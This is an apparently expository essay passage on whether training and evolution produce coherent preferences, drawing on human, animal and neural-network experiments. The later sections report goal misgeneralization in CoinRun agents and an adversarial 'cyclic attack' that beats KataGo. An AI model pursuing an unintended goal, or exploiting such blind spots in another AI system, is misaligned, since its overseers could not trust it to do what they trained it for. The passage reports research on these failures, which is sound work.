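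Counts also make the arithmetic easier. With natural frequencies, you only need to divide 8 by 8 + 95. With probabilities, you have to multiply 0.01 by 0.8, multiply 0.99 by 0.096, add the results and then divide. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez argued in 2001 that counts help because they show how the smaller groups fit inside the larger ones, and that people can also do well with chances if the problem makes this clear. The experiments therefore show that people's coherence depends on how a problem presents the numbers, but they give much weaker support to the claim that this dependence comes from the ancestral environment.

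### How far evolution resembles machine training

Evolution is an imperfect comparison for machine training, partly because the genome holds so little information. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, or at most 750 megabytes. A language model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Gradient-based training also adjusts those weights directly, whereas evolution changes genes, which build a brain and determine what it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns from its own experience.

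A genome has no room for a separate rule for every pair of options, so if compact solutions favoured coherence, animals should be more coherent than large networks. Animals rely on compact rules, but these rules often seem to compare options with each other or depend on recent conditions. This evidence counts against the idea that pressure for compactness is enough to produce a consistent ranking.

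Variety doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Fawcett and colleagues' account even implies that a more variable environment can produce more apparent inconsistency, because the options there carry more information about the future. Whether this applies to a neural network depends on its training. Developers usually shuffle training examples, so the options in one question may reveal nothing about the next, in which case the network lacks the bird's reason for cycling. But in a task with many steps, a network might learn to use the available options as a forecast, as the bird does.

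In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope objects to treating modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and deployed in another. People who predict a sharp left turn, in which AI systems' abilities suddenly extend much further than their good behaviour, often make this comparison. Pope answers that evolution didn't train anyone's behaviour directly. It shaped a learning process and a set of rewards, and each person then learns in the environment she grows up in. Someone who loves ice cream has eaten it and found it rewarding, so in his view she is the product of a new training run in a world with ice cream. He thinks learning within a person's lifetime is a better comparison for machine training.

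Pope's point changes how to read the animal experiments. The starlings that preferred the informative option had learned about it by trying it repeatedly. They lost food by choosing it, yet their learning didn't correct the mistake. Evolution may have given them a reward system that makes a signal of food rewarding in itself. If so, their learning was never penalized for the choice, despite the lost food. Evolution's training distribution would then still matter, but through its effect on what an animal finds rewarding. The closest counterpart in AI would be a developer who designs a reward for one set of tasks and then uses it to train a system on another.

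Experiments could make the comparison with training closer. Psychologists have trained individual animals on neighbouring pairs in a ranking and then tested them on the other pairs, which controls what the animal learned in its lifetime but not what its ancestors faced. Fawcett and colleagues suggest controlling the ancestral conditions too, through experimental evolution in fruit flies, nematodes or other species with short generations. Researchers could breed some populations in which a choice between two odours affects survival and others that never meet that pair, and compare how often preferences form cycles. In the worm whose odour preferences already form a cycle, they could also check whether the cycle disappears only in populations where it reduces survival.

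## Experiments that make people pay for inconsistency

Experimenters can't breed people for consistency, as biologists could breed worms, but they can make people pay for an inconsistency in one task and then give them another task where it costs nothing. If people become consistent in the second task too, the correction has transferred. Most of these experiments use preference reversal, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down.

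### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The safer of two bets offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The riskier one offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safer bet, but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one.

Suppose a woman chooses the safer of two bets but values it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. If she will trade on those terms, an experimenter can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer bet she prefers, and buy that back for $3. She then has no bet and is $2 poorer.

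Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported the pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). According to Braga's (2003) research review, *Preference Reversal*, when their bets had real payoffs, people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in only 5%. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough, which inflates the price of a bet with a $16 prize much more than that of a bet with a $4 prize. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics, but reproduced it.

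In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the source of the conflict by asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum. For the woman above, a suitable sum would be $4, which lies between her two prices. In 66% of the reversals they could classify this way, people chose the sum over each bet, although they had priced the riskier bet above it. In another 18%, both prices conflicted with people's choices. Only 10% were true cycles of choice. So most reversals come from the price people put on the riskier bet, and a person can repair them by changing how she prices bets, without changing which bet she would rather play.

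### Trading against people until they stop

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made people pay for their preference reversals. Each person saw a pair of bets, said which she preferred and named a fair price for each, knowing that the experimenter could make her trade on those terms. If her prices conflicted with her choice, the experimenter put her through one cycle of trades that lost her real money, then asked about the same pair again. The experimenter repeated this until her prices agreed with her choice, then moved on to the next pair.

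Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair. They stopped after an average of 1.7 trips around the loop. We can use Braga's account of the later pairs to separate people who had lost money from people who hadn't.

| Group | People | Reversed on second pair | Reversed on third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed on first pair | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| First reversed on second pair | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Reversed on neither | 43 | 0 | 6 |

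On the third pair, one of the 40 people who had already lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who hadn't. People probably learned more from losing money than this difference suggests, because the 40 had already shown they were prone to reversals.

The lesson carried over to new bets, but this is a weak form of transfer because those bets had the same penalty. It is also unclear what people learned. Braga points out that they had no chance of playing the bets, so their feelings about the bets didn't matter. Someone could have kept her money by pricing every bet at $1, a trick specific to this game, without changing her preferences.

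An earlier experiment, by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien in 1985, let people play some of the bets. It had two identical runs of six pairs each. People who lost money to the experimenter's trades in the first run reversed an average of 2.42 pairs in that run and 1.60 in the second. In a group that faced no such trades, the average fell from 1.89 to 1.68. Arkes and colleagues interpreted the same experiment as showing that reversals became less costly but not less frequent. On either interpretation, one round of losses was far from enough to make people consistent when they had a stake in the bets.

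### Spillover to a setting without a penalty

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether trading against people's preference reversals in one setting would also reduce reversals in another. In the second setting, no one traded against the reversals, the bets were hypothetical, and some of the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Arkes and colleagues report that the reversal rate in the first setting began at 33%, halved after three rounds of trades and was below 5% after the ninth. Reversals also declined in the second setting.

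So the gain in consistency carried over from one setting to the other, but people achieved it by lowering the prices they stated, mainly for the riskier bet. Both settings also used the same kind of task, in which people chose between two bets and priced each one. The experiment therefore shows that the gain carried over to new prizes and hypothetical stakes, but not that it would carry over to a different kind of inconsistency.

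People may not need to lose money for this to happen. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe a 2007 follow-up by Cherry and Shogren in which the experimenters only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples, and the effects were similar. This makes the spillover weaker evidence about selection, because a person who understands why her answers would lose money can apply that explanation wherever it fits. A process that only adjusts behaviour after a bad score has no explanation to apply.

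Cherry and Shogren also found that people who had been through real or hypothetical money pumps later put lower prices on long-shot bets presented one at a time. They may have learned to value long shots more accurately, or they may just have got into the habit of naming low prices. If the riskier bet is really worth $3 to the woman, cutting her price from $5 to $3.50 makes it more accurate, but cutting it to $1 makes it too low instead of too high.

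### Markets that punish only some mistakes

People rarely encounter money pumps outside confidence tricks. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people avoid these tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences. So they studied what people learn from repeated buying and selling when nobody is trying to exploit them.

They wanted to test the idea that market experience corrects only those errors that have proved costly. Suppose a bidder would value a bet at £3 if she thought carefully, but bids £5. If the market price is £4, she buys the bet and overpays by £1, so she has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2, she gets a bargain, and if it is £6, she buys nothing. In both of those cases her mistake costs her nothing, so she has no reason to correct it. This is the argument that selection corrects only the errors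 it penalizes, applied to one person's learning.

Loomes and colleagues had 175 people trade in groups of five or seven, with six rounds of each auction. The riskier bet offered a 19% chance of £18 and the safer one an 81% chance of £4. After all the auctions, each person chose between the two bets.

| Prices used | Round | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher |
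|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | First | 49 | 10 |
| Selling | Sixth | 42 | 19 |
| Buying | First | 39 | 10 |
| Buying | Sixth | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals did not fall in either kind of market, but trading the same bets did reduce a different inconsistency. In the first round, people asked more to sell a bet than they offered to buy it. By the sixth round this gap had narrowed, and among the traders whose bids set the market price it was no longer statistically significant.

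Cox and Grether had reported a more encouraging result in 1996. At first in one of their auctions, 75% of the people who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher, but after five rounds only 28% did. Among people who chose the riskier bet, the share who priced the safer one higher rose from 8% to 33%. Cox and Grether's participants usually played the bets and saw the results between rounds, while those of Loomes and colleagues didn't. Cox and Grether's participants may also have copied the market price, which in this auction was the second-lowest asking price, so copying it would have pulled most people's prices down.

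Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, tried to separate these explanations in two experiments. They found little sign that people followed market prices, but strong evidence that people lowered their bids after bad results. That habit lowers the price of the $16 bet described earlier more than the price of the $4 bet, because people lose the $16 bet more often. Over five plays, the chance of losing at least once is 99.7% for the $16 bet and 13% for the $4 bet.

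At first this removes the usual reversal, because the riskier bet was overpriced. But nothing in this habit keeps prices from falling further once they match people's choices. Braga and colleagues found that with continued exposure people began to make the opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher. Their prices matched their choices only for a while as the prices fell. Arkes and colleagues note that the researchers attributed this unusual result to a feature of their procedure, so it may not be common. Still, it shows that a test for consistency can give a misleading result if it is run during the period when prices and choices happen to match.

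### Traders and unfamiliar goods

The gap between selling and buying prices is one sign of the endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because one owns it. Researchers can also test for it by randomly giving half of a group mugs and the other half chocolate bars, then letting anyone swap for the other item. Suppose 70% of people prefer mugs. Then 30% of those with mugs should swap, and so should 70% of those with chocolate, which averages 50%. The average is 50% whatever share prefers mugs. If far fewer people swap, some people must prefer the mug when they hold the mug and the chocolate when they hold the chocolate.

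In 2003 the economist John List reported on people who traded sports cards and other collectibles. The most experienced dealers showed no endowment effect, according to the summary of his finding in Engelmann and Hollard's *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”* (2009). In 2004 List extended the test to mugs and chocolate bars, with more than 375 people from a sports card market. The experienced traders again swapped about as often as people with consistent preferences would, even though they didn't deal in these goods. This is good evidence of transfer if trading caused the consistency. But people who feel no attachment to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers.

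In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) addressed that problem by arranging for people to gain market experience instead of comparing people who had already chosen to trade. He concluded that experience alone can remove the gap between buying and selling prices.

To find out what trading experience changes, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) made some people trade away what they owned in a series of exchanges. Those people showed no endowment effect in a later test. This suggests that unease about trading, rather than an especially strong liking for one's own mug, keeps people from exchanging. A person who loses that unease will be more consistent with any goods she might swap, which would explain why List's traders did well with mugs. The unease would also explain why people learn slowly in ordinary markets, since someone who refuses every exchange never finds out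 what she missed.

List and Millimet (2005), in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, looked for a broader effect in more than 380 people aged 6 to 18. They assigned some participants to get market experience and tested whether participants' choices fit a single ranking. Because not everyone complied with the assignment, they estimated a range for the effect rather than a single figure. In the version published in 2008, they reported considerable evidence that market experience made choices more consistent.

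However, expertise in a market doesn't remove every inconsistency, even for the goods sold there. Loomes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which List found that professional sports card dealers could value a set of cards less when it included some extra, inferior cards. A dealer could throw the inferior cards away, so adding them can't make the set worth less.

### What inconsistency costs in ordinary life

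Experimenters created the penalties in most of these studies, and it is unclear how often people face such penalties in ordinary life. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence. In 107 articles on money pumps and related topics, they found no one who had been repeatedly exploited through a cycle among three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversal and similar inconsistencies, only four tested whether people suffered losses as a result, and in all four the losses led people to reverse their preferences less or lose less. None of 200 publications on choices that change when a third option appears showed that anyone suffered losses from the inconsistency.

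Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of inconsistency that left people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, but the team thought only one deserved further scrutiny. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real money, but neither experiment tested whether people would keep breaking the rule once someone exploited them.

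Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to measure, or may have found none and been unable to publish the result.

Even in experiments with real money, a reversal can cost very little. Researchers often ask for the lowest price a person would accept for a bet, then draw an offer at random and buy the bet if the offer is high enough. Suppose a woman values a bet at $3 but asks for $5, and offers range evenly from nothing to $10. She loses money only if the offer falls between $3 and $5, which happens one time in five and costs her $1 on average, so her expected loss is 20 cents. If the experimenter carries out only one of her 18 decisions, the expected loss is about one cent.

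Glenn Harrison made a calculation of this kind for one experiment in 1994 and got 0.64 cents per decision. Braga objects that nobody can observe a person's true value for a bet, so the actual cost may have been several times higher. But when Harrison doubled the expected cost of a given mistake by halving the range of offers, reversals stayed about as common. A penalty of a cent or two may be too small to notice, let alone learn from.

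Some evidence even suggests that inconsistent people do better. Arkes and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Berg, Eckel and Johnson, who gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after the researchers adjusted for risk attitudes and household income. But average earnings are only one goal, and a cautious person can consistently give up some money for more certainty. In a later study of prostate testing, Berg and colleagues surveyed 125 academics, almost all of them economists. They found no correlation between the consistency and the accuracy of beliefs, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

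The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a 2014 study by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman. They gave more than 1,000 Dutch adults a series of budget decisions and measured how closely each person's choices fit a single ranking. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth. The researchers controlled for many other differences between households, but something like care with numbers may still explain the connection by improving both people's answers and their savings. Arkes and colleagues had set aside an earlier study, which linked poor performance on decision problems to harmful risk-taking, because it didn't trace the harm to inconsistency in the same area of life, and the same objection applies here.

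Inconsistency can also do serious harm without penalizing the person responsible. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 judges and other legal professionals evaluated rape cases where the only evidence was a DNA match. When the case file gave the reliability of the match as probabilities, 45% of them found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% when it gave the same information as counts. This inconsistency could send a defendant to prison, but the judge would lose nothing and might never learn of it.

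If Arkes and colleagues are right about the costs, much human incoherence goes unpenalized even in familiar conditions. People choose between things and put prices on them every day, so we don't need unfamiliarity to explain why their choices and prices don't match. The selection argument would then predict consistency mainly where inconsistent behaviour quickly causes a loss that the individual can't pass on to others. Arkes and colleagues give the example of *A. burtoni*, a fish whose males fight over territory. By watching other males fight in pairs, a male can work out how two rivals rank even if he has never seen them fight each other. A male who got the order wrong might attack a much stronger fish.

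## Controlled tests of learners on cases they were never trained on

When a male *A. burtoni* ranks two rivals he has never seen fight each other, he is making a transitive inference. Psychologists test this kind of inference with experiments that suit the argument about selection, because the experimenter decides exactly which choices training rewards and which it leaves out.

In the standard transitive inference test, an animal sees five arbitrary pictures, A to E, two at a time. It gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Once it does this reliably, the experimenter offers it pairs it has never seen. The most informative new pair is B and D. An animal could get any pair containing A or E right just by remembering that choosing A always earned food and choosing E never did. But B and D were each the right choice in one training pair and the wrong choice in another.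 As *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* explains, their reward histories therefore give no reason to prefer either.

The B–D pair is also a direct test for unpenalized incoherence. An animal that has mastered the training pairs takes B over C and C over D. If it then takes D over B, its preferences form a cycle that training never penalized, because B and D never appeared together. The same goes for any other untrained pair, since a chain of trained choices connects its two members.

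### Monkeys, pigeons and hens

Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers ran the first such test on animals in 1977, with squirrel monkeys. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) report that the squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children on all the pairs, including the new ones. By 2017 researchers had found some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species, though Benard and Giurfa reported in 2004 that honeybees were an exception.

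Animals that pass the test still make many mistakes. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, four hens learned the neighbouring pairs of six items. Over 36 unrewarded test trials, each hen chose correctly significantly more often than chance. All four also did so on B–E alone, but only two did on B–D and one on C–E. Most species show this distance effect, choosing correctly more often when the two items are further apart in the order.

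These results might not require any knowledge of the order. B often appears alongside A, which always earns food, so the birds might come to value B by association. Olga Lazareva and Edward Wasserman tested this by giving pigeons hundreds of extra D–E trials, in which choosing D always earned food. If the birds relied on reward histories, they should then have preferred D to B. They still consistently chose B, while every reward-based model the researchers simulated either fell to chance or chose D much more often at first.

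Jensen and colleagues ran a similar test on three macaques and 33 students, using lists of seven items. They began with only F–G trials, and the monkeys soon chose F about 90% of the time. Then they paired F with items that were new to the animals and came earlier in the list. On the first such trial, the monkeys chose F less than half the time, whereas the students chose it about 80% of the time but quickly corrected themselves.

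The monkeys had an advantage, though, because they had done such tasks before, and each went through 20 to 76 sessions with new pictures every time. In every session, F lost to whatever new item appeared next to it. The monkeys had learned something about lists that carried over to new pictures, but training had rewarded them for it many times.

Transitive inference can also fail when rewards are unreliable. *Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference* reports such a failure in a preliminary study, and *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* discusses another. Natural rewards are often unreliable, so laboratory results may overstate how consistent animals are in the wild.

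*Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* (2026) reports that people who had seen the same few comparisons formed rankings that were stable and self-consistent but differed from person to person and from the true order.

Results from animals can't show whether learning alone produces coherence, because evolution may already have penalized cycles of this kind in species where misjudging a rival's rank is harmful. A newly built neural network has no evolutionary history, so testing one avoids this problem.

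### How a network represents a pair

Most neural networks fall somewhere between the table that stores an answer for each pair and the learner that stores one number for each item. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, worked out what such networks do with pairs they have never seen. In their theory, the score for choosing item *j* over item *k* has two parts:

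score = (*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ) + *t*ⱼₖ

The network chooses *j* if the score is positive and *k* if it is negative. Every pair that contains *j* shares the number *r*ⱼ, but the adjustment *t*ⱼₖ applies only to the pair of *j* and *k*. The adjustment is zero for an untrained pair, so the score depends only on the item numbers.

How much the network relies on each part depends on how it represents a pair. Suppose we measure similarity on a scale where a pair has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to a pair that has no item in the same position. If A–B and A–C have similarity *s*, the network's conjunctivity factor is

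*α* = 1 − 2*s*

When *α* is 0, the network represents a pair as two separate items side by side. When *α* is 1, it treats A–B and A–C as unrelated, as the table does. A typical network with one hidden layer has an *α* of about 0.15.

Many settings of the numbers fit the training pairs, and common training methods tend to find one with small weights. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, write the quantity that such training keeps small as

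2 / (1 − *α*) × (sum of all *r*²) + 1 / *α* × (sum of all *t*²)

B's item number helps with both A–B and B–C, while the adjustment for A–B helps only with that pair. Unless *α* is 1, the network therefore learns the pairs at least partly through item numbers. This is a version of the argument that shared structure saves storage, applied to the size of the weights instead of the number of entries.

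With five items, and training that brings the score for every neighbouring pair to exactly 1, the formula gives these scores for two untrained pairs:

| *α* | B over D | A over E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 0.92 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are positive whenever *α* is below 1, so the network chooses transitively although nobody told it that the items have an order. They are also larger for A–E than for B–D, which would explain the distance effect, since random noise is less likely to reverse a large score. At an *α* of 0.5, a little noise would often make the network choose D over B.

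Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, get the same two results from least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. But Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015), in *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*, note that learners that rely only on the reward associated with each item routinely get untrained pairs wrong. A learner that only records how often each item was the right choice gives B, C and D the same number, so its preferences form no cycles, but it can't choose among those three items.

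### Where transitivity breaks down

The theory assumes that a network's representation of pairs stays fixed while the network learns how to use it. Lippl and colleagues also studied networks whose representations change a great deal during training, and found that these generalized poorly. These networks also tend towards small weights, but in their case it is the internal weights that stay small, which produces a representation in which untrained choices needn't be transitive. A bias towards small weights can therefore make choices more coherent in one network and less coherent in another.

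Reshaping representations can also help. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found that it makes networks better at judging whether two things are the same or different, while networks with nearly fixed representations need exhaustive training on this task and are easily misled by irrelevant details.

Networks with identical training scores can also differ in coherence. In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024), Kay, Biderman and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward in time, on the neighbouring pairs in an ordered list of seven items. The networks received one item and then, after a delay, the other, so they had to retain the first. Kay and colleagues trained 200 networks in each of ten designs, which differed in whether training could change all the connections,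 how heavily it penalized large weights and activity, and how large the initial weights were. All 2,000 networks chose correctly on every training pair. The table gives the number in each design that also chose correctly on every untrained pair.

| Constraints on weights and activity | All connections trainable | Only recurrent connections trainable |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest | 200 | 200 |
| Tight | 200 | 181 |
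| Intermediate | 198 | 165 |
| Loose | 192 | 110 |
| Loosest | 162 | 65 |

In the design with the fewest successes, about two thirds of the networks failed on at least one untrained pair, even though they got every training pair right. No networks failed in the two designs with the tightest constraints. Simpler networks that saw both items at once never failed in 200 attempts. Unpenalized incoherence therefore persists in some learners but not in others trained on the same pairs, and the constraints on the network accounted for much of the difference in these experiments.

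Cheng and Lippl examined what happens when training rewards a cycle. They used nine items, A to I, and rewarded learners for choosing the earlier item in each neighbouring pair. They also rewarded F over D, which reverses the order. Together with D over E and E over F, this means that a learner that gets every training pair right must have a cycle among D, E and F. Ideally, the cycle stays confined to those three items, and the learner still chooses C over G when it first meets that pair.

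But small weights can spread the incoherence to other pairs. The smallest item numbers that keep A, B, C and D in order, one unit apart, are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The same four numbers work for F, G, H and I, so G gets 0.5 while C gets −0.5, and the learner chooses G over C. Another solution gives D, E and F the same number, which keeps C above G but makes the other item numbers larger in magnitude. In the theory, the learner's solution falls between these two, and it is closer to the first when the learner can memorize single pairs easily.

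Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on rankings of sports teams and poker hands with the same structure. The models generally did well on new pairs from the same side of the exception. On new pairs from opposite sides, such as C–G, results varied widely, and some models were wrong more often than right. When they trained only a model's final layer and penalized changes to it more heavily, its answers on C–G eventually became systematically wrong. Rewarding one incoherent choice in training can therefore affect choices that training never scored.

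Transformers can also learn an order from their prompt instead of storing it in their weights. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in small transformers, using seven images and asking only about neighbours during training. When the order was the same throughout training, the transformers stored it in their weights and did better than chance on untrained pairs at every distance. When each prompt set out a new order by listing every neighbouring pair with its answer, the transformers learned to find the matching pair and copy the answer. That method answers every training question correctly but doesn't work for pairs the prompt doesn't list, such as B–D, and the transformers showed no transitive inference on those pairs.

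Geerts and colleagues made these copying transformers transitive in two ways. One was to add pairs that weren't neighbours to the training data, which penalizes the errors directly. The other was to train the transformers first on a different task, estimating linear relationships from examples in the prompt. This is a clear case of transfer, because that task never penalized a cyclic choice. It also suggests that transfer depends on whether the earlier task teaches a network to place things on a line. Geerts and colleagues also found that large language models gave more transitive answers when an order matched facts the models had already learned than when it appeared only in the prompt.

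### How many tasks make a general method win

The copying transformers had a special-purpose method that achieved a perfect score. Raising task diversity can make such methods harder to learn. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much diversity this takes for regression problems.

Each task in the experiment was a hidden rule that multiplied eight inputs by eight fixed numbers, summed the results and added random noise. A transformer had to predict the output for each new set of inputs from up to 16 examples in its prompt. The researchers trained transformers on fixed collections of rules, varying the number of rules, and then tested them on rules outside those collections.

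A version with one input shows the difference the experiment tests for. Suppose training used only two rules, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the prompt shows that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6. A specialist limited to those two rules will choose the closer one, "multiply by 2", and predict that 3 gives 6. A general method estimates the multiplier from the examples. At the experiment's noise level, it predicts about 8.6, slightly below 9 because it allows for noise and favors multipliers near zero.

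If training uses only those two rules, the specialist gets the best possible training score, because it can identify the right rule from very few examples. The same is true for any finite collection of rules, although the advantage shrinks as the collection grows. A process that always found the highest-scoring method would therefore produce a specialist.

With up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved like the specialist and did poorly on new rules. As the number of rules grew, its predictions moved towards those of the general method. More training on the same rules made the transformer more like the specialist below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and more like the general method above it. Above the threshold, it solved new rules about as well as any method could, though its training score was slightly worse than the specialist's would have been.

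This supports the diversity argument more strongly than a tie between the two methods would have, because training produced the general method even though the specialist scored better. Other results also fit the argument. A smaller transformer crossed over between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, as expected if limited capacity makes rules harder to memorize. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, though it made the transformer's predictions worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from eight to 16 and then to 32, a modest increase given how much faster the range of possible rules grows.

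Two papers from 2025 offer an explanation for the threshold. Liam Carroll and colleagues, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied transformers that first behave like the general method and later specialize. They attribute the change to a trade-off between a solution's training error and its complexity, with error counting for more as training goes on. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to predict transformers' outputs throughout training, and found that the switch to memorizing comes later when there are more tasks.

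On this account, the threshold could depend partly on how long training lasts, because a transformer trained on slightly more tasks than the threshold might eventually specialize. Raventós and colleagues had already tested for this by training small transformers four times as long, and the threshold didn't move. Much longer runs might still move it. The figure of 16,384 also can't be applied directly to a language model, because it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

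Both the specialist and the general method are coherent, however. The specialist assigns consistent probabilities to the rules it was trained on and zero to all others, so its failure on a new rule comes from a false assumption rather than incoherence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that diversity can produce general solutions, but it doesn't test whether they are more coherent than the specialized ones they replace.

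### Running past the coin

Training can include thousands of different situations without any that distinguish the intended goal from another goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The game generates a new layout for each level, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

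A score alone can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where it was in a new place. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. The trained agent mostly ran into coins that happened to be in its way.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and doing so more often helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of such levels, as in the later experiment, it loses about 0.08 points per level on average across training levels (0.02 × 0.41 × 10), which is less than 1% of the available score. This small penalty was enough to correct the agents' behaviour, presumably because going to the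 coin is not much harder to learn than going to the end.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins placed randomly in only the rightmost fifth of a level could then find coins anywhere. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the area around the top right corner where the cheese could be. Agents kept using the location as a guide until that area was quite large. The amount of variety needed in training therefore depends on the game, even when the mistake is similar.

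Researchers have also tried to correct an agent's goal after training. In the 2023 experiment, an agent using a method called ACE reportedly learned to go for the coin by playing levels with randomly placed coins, although it received no information about rewards in those levels.

The CoinRun agent learned an unintended goal but showed no sign of incoherence. An agent that always prefers the end of the level to the coin ranks the two consistently. Training never made it choose between them, so its score couldn't determine which it would pursue. Langosco and colleagues found the same in another maze, where they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests a fairly stable preference for colour over shape.

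The CoinRun agent did have an internal conflict, though. Its actor chooses moves, and its critic predicts future reward to guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move in one direction, right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to a location. Moving right led to that location in every training level, so training didn't penalize the mismatch. The mismatch also didn't make the agent's choices cyclic, because the critic doesn't affect the agent's moves after training.

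### Go programs and positions they seldom meet

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human and learned largely by playing against itself. In Go, a player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, trained specifically to beat KataGo, that discovered a strategy called a cyclic attack. The second program lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not recognize the threat until it is too late.

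The attack worked even when KataGo's search visited positions up to 10 million times before each move, so more search was not enough to remove the weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained program. The researchers adapted an earlier attacker, which then won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attacker and from another that tricked KataGo into giving away two stones. The researchers adapted the attacker again, and it won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even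 when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

The extra training helped, since neither attacker won as often as the original attacker had against a version of KataGo without that training. But the last attacker succeeded with a larger, more oblong ring than the original. KataGo's defence did not fully carry over from the rings it had trained against to rings of other shapes, although a person who understood the danger would immediately recognise the same danger in the new shapes.

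Most of this is plain error. KataGo still chose moves that it rated as likely to win, but its ratings were wrong. The error can also involve incoherence, because a position is only as good for KataGo as the worst position its opponent can force from there. If KataGo rates a position as safe but then rates it as lost after a reply the opponent could always have made, the two ratings conflict. Any program that can't search the whole game will have some such conflicts, and self-play training corrects those that arise often. Rings in danger of capture were presumably rare in KataGo's games against itself, so misjudging them had lost it few games until someone built an opponent that produced them in every game.

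## Consistency of belief in language models and training that targets it

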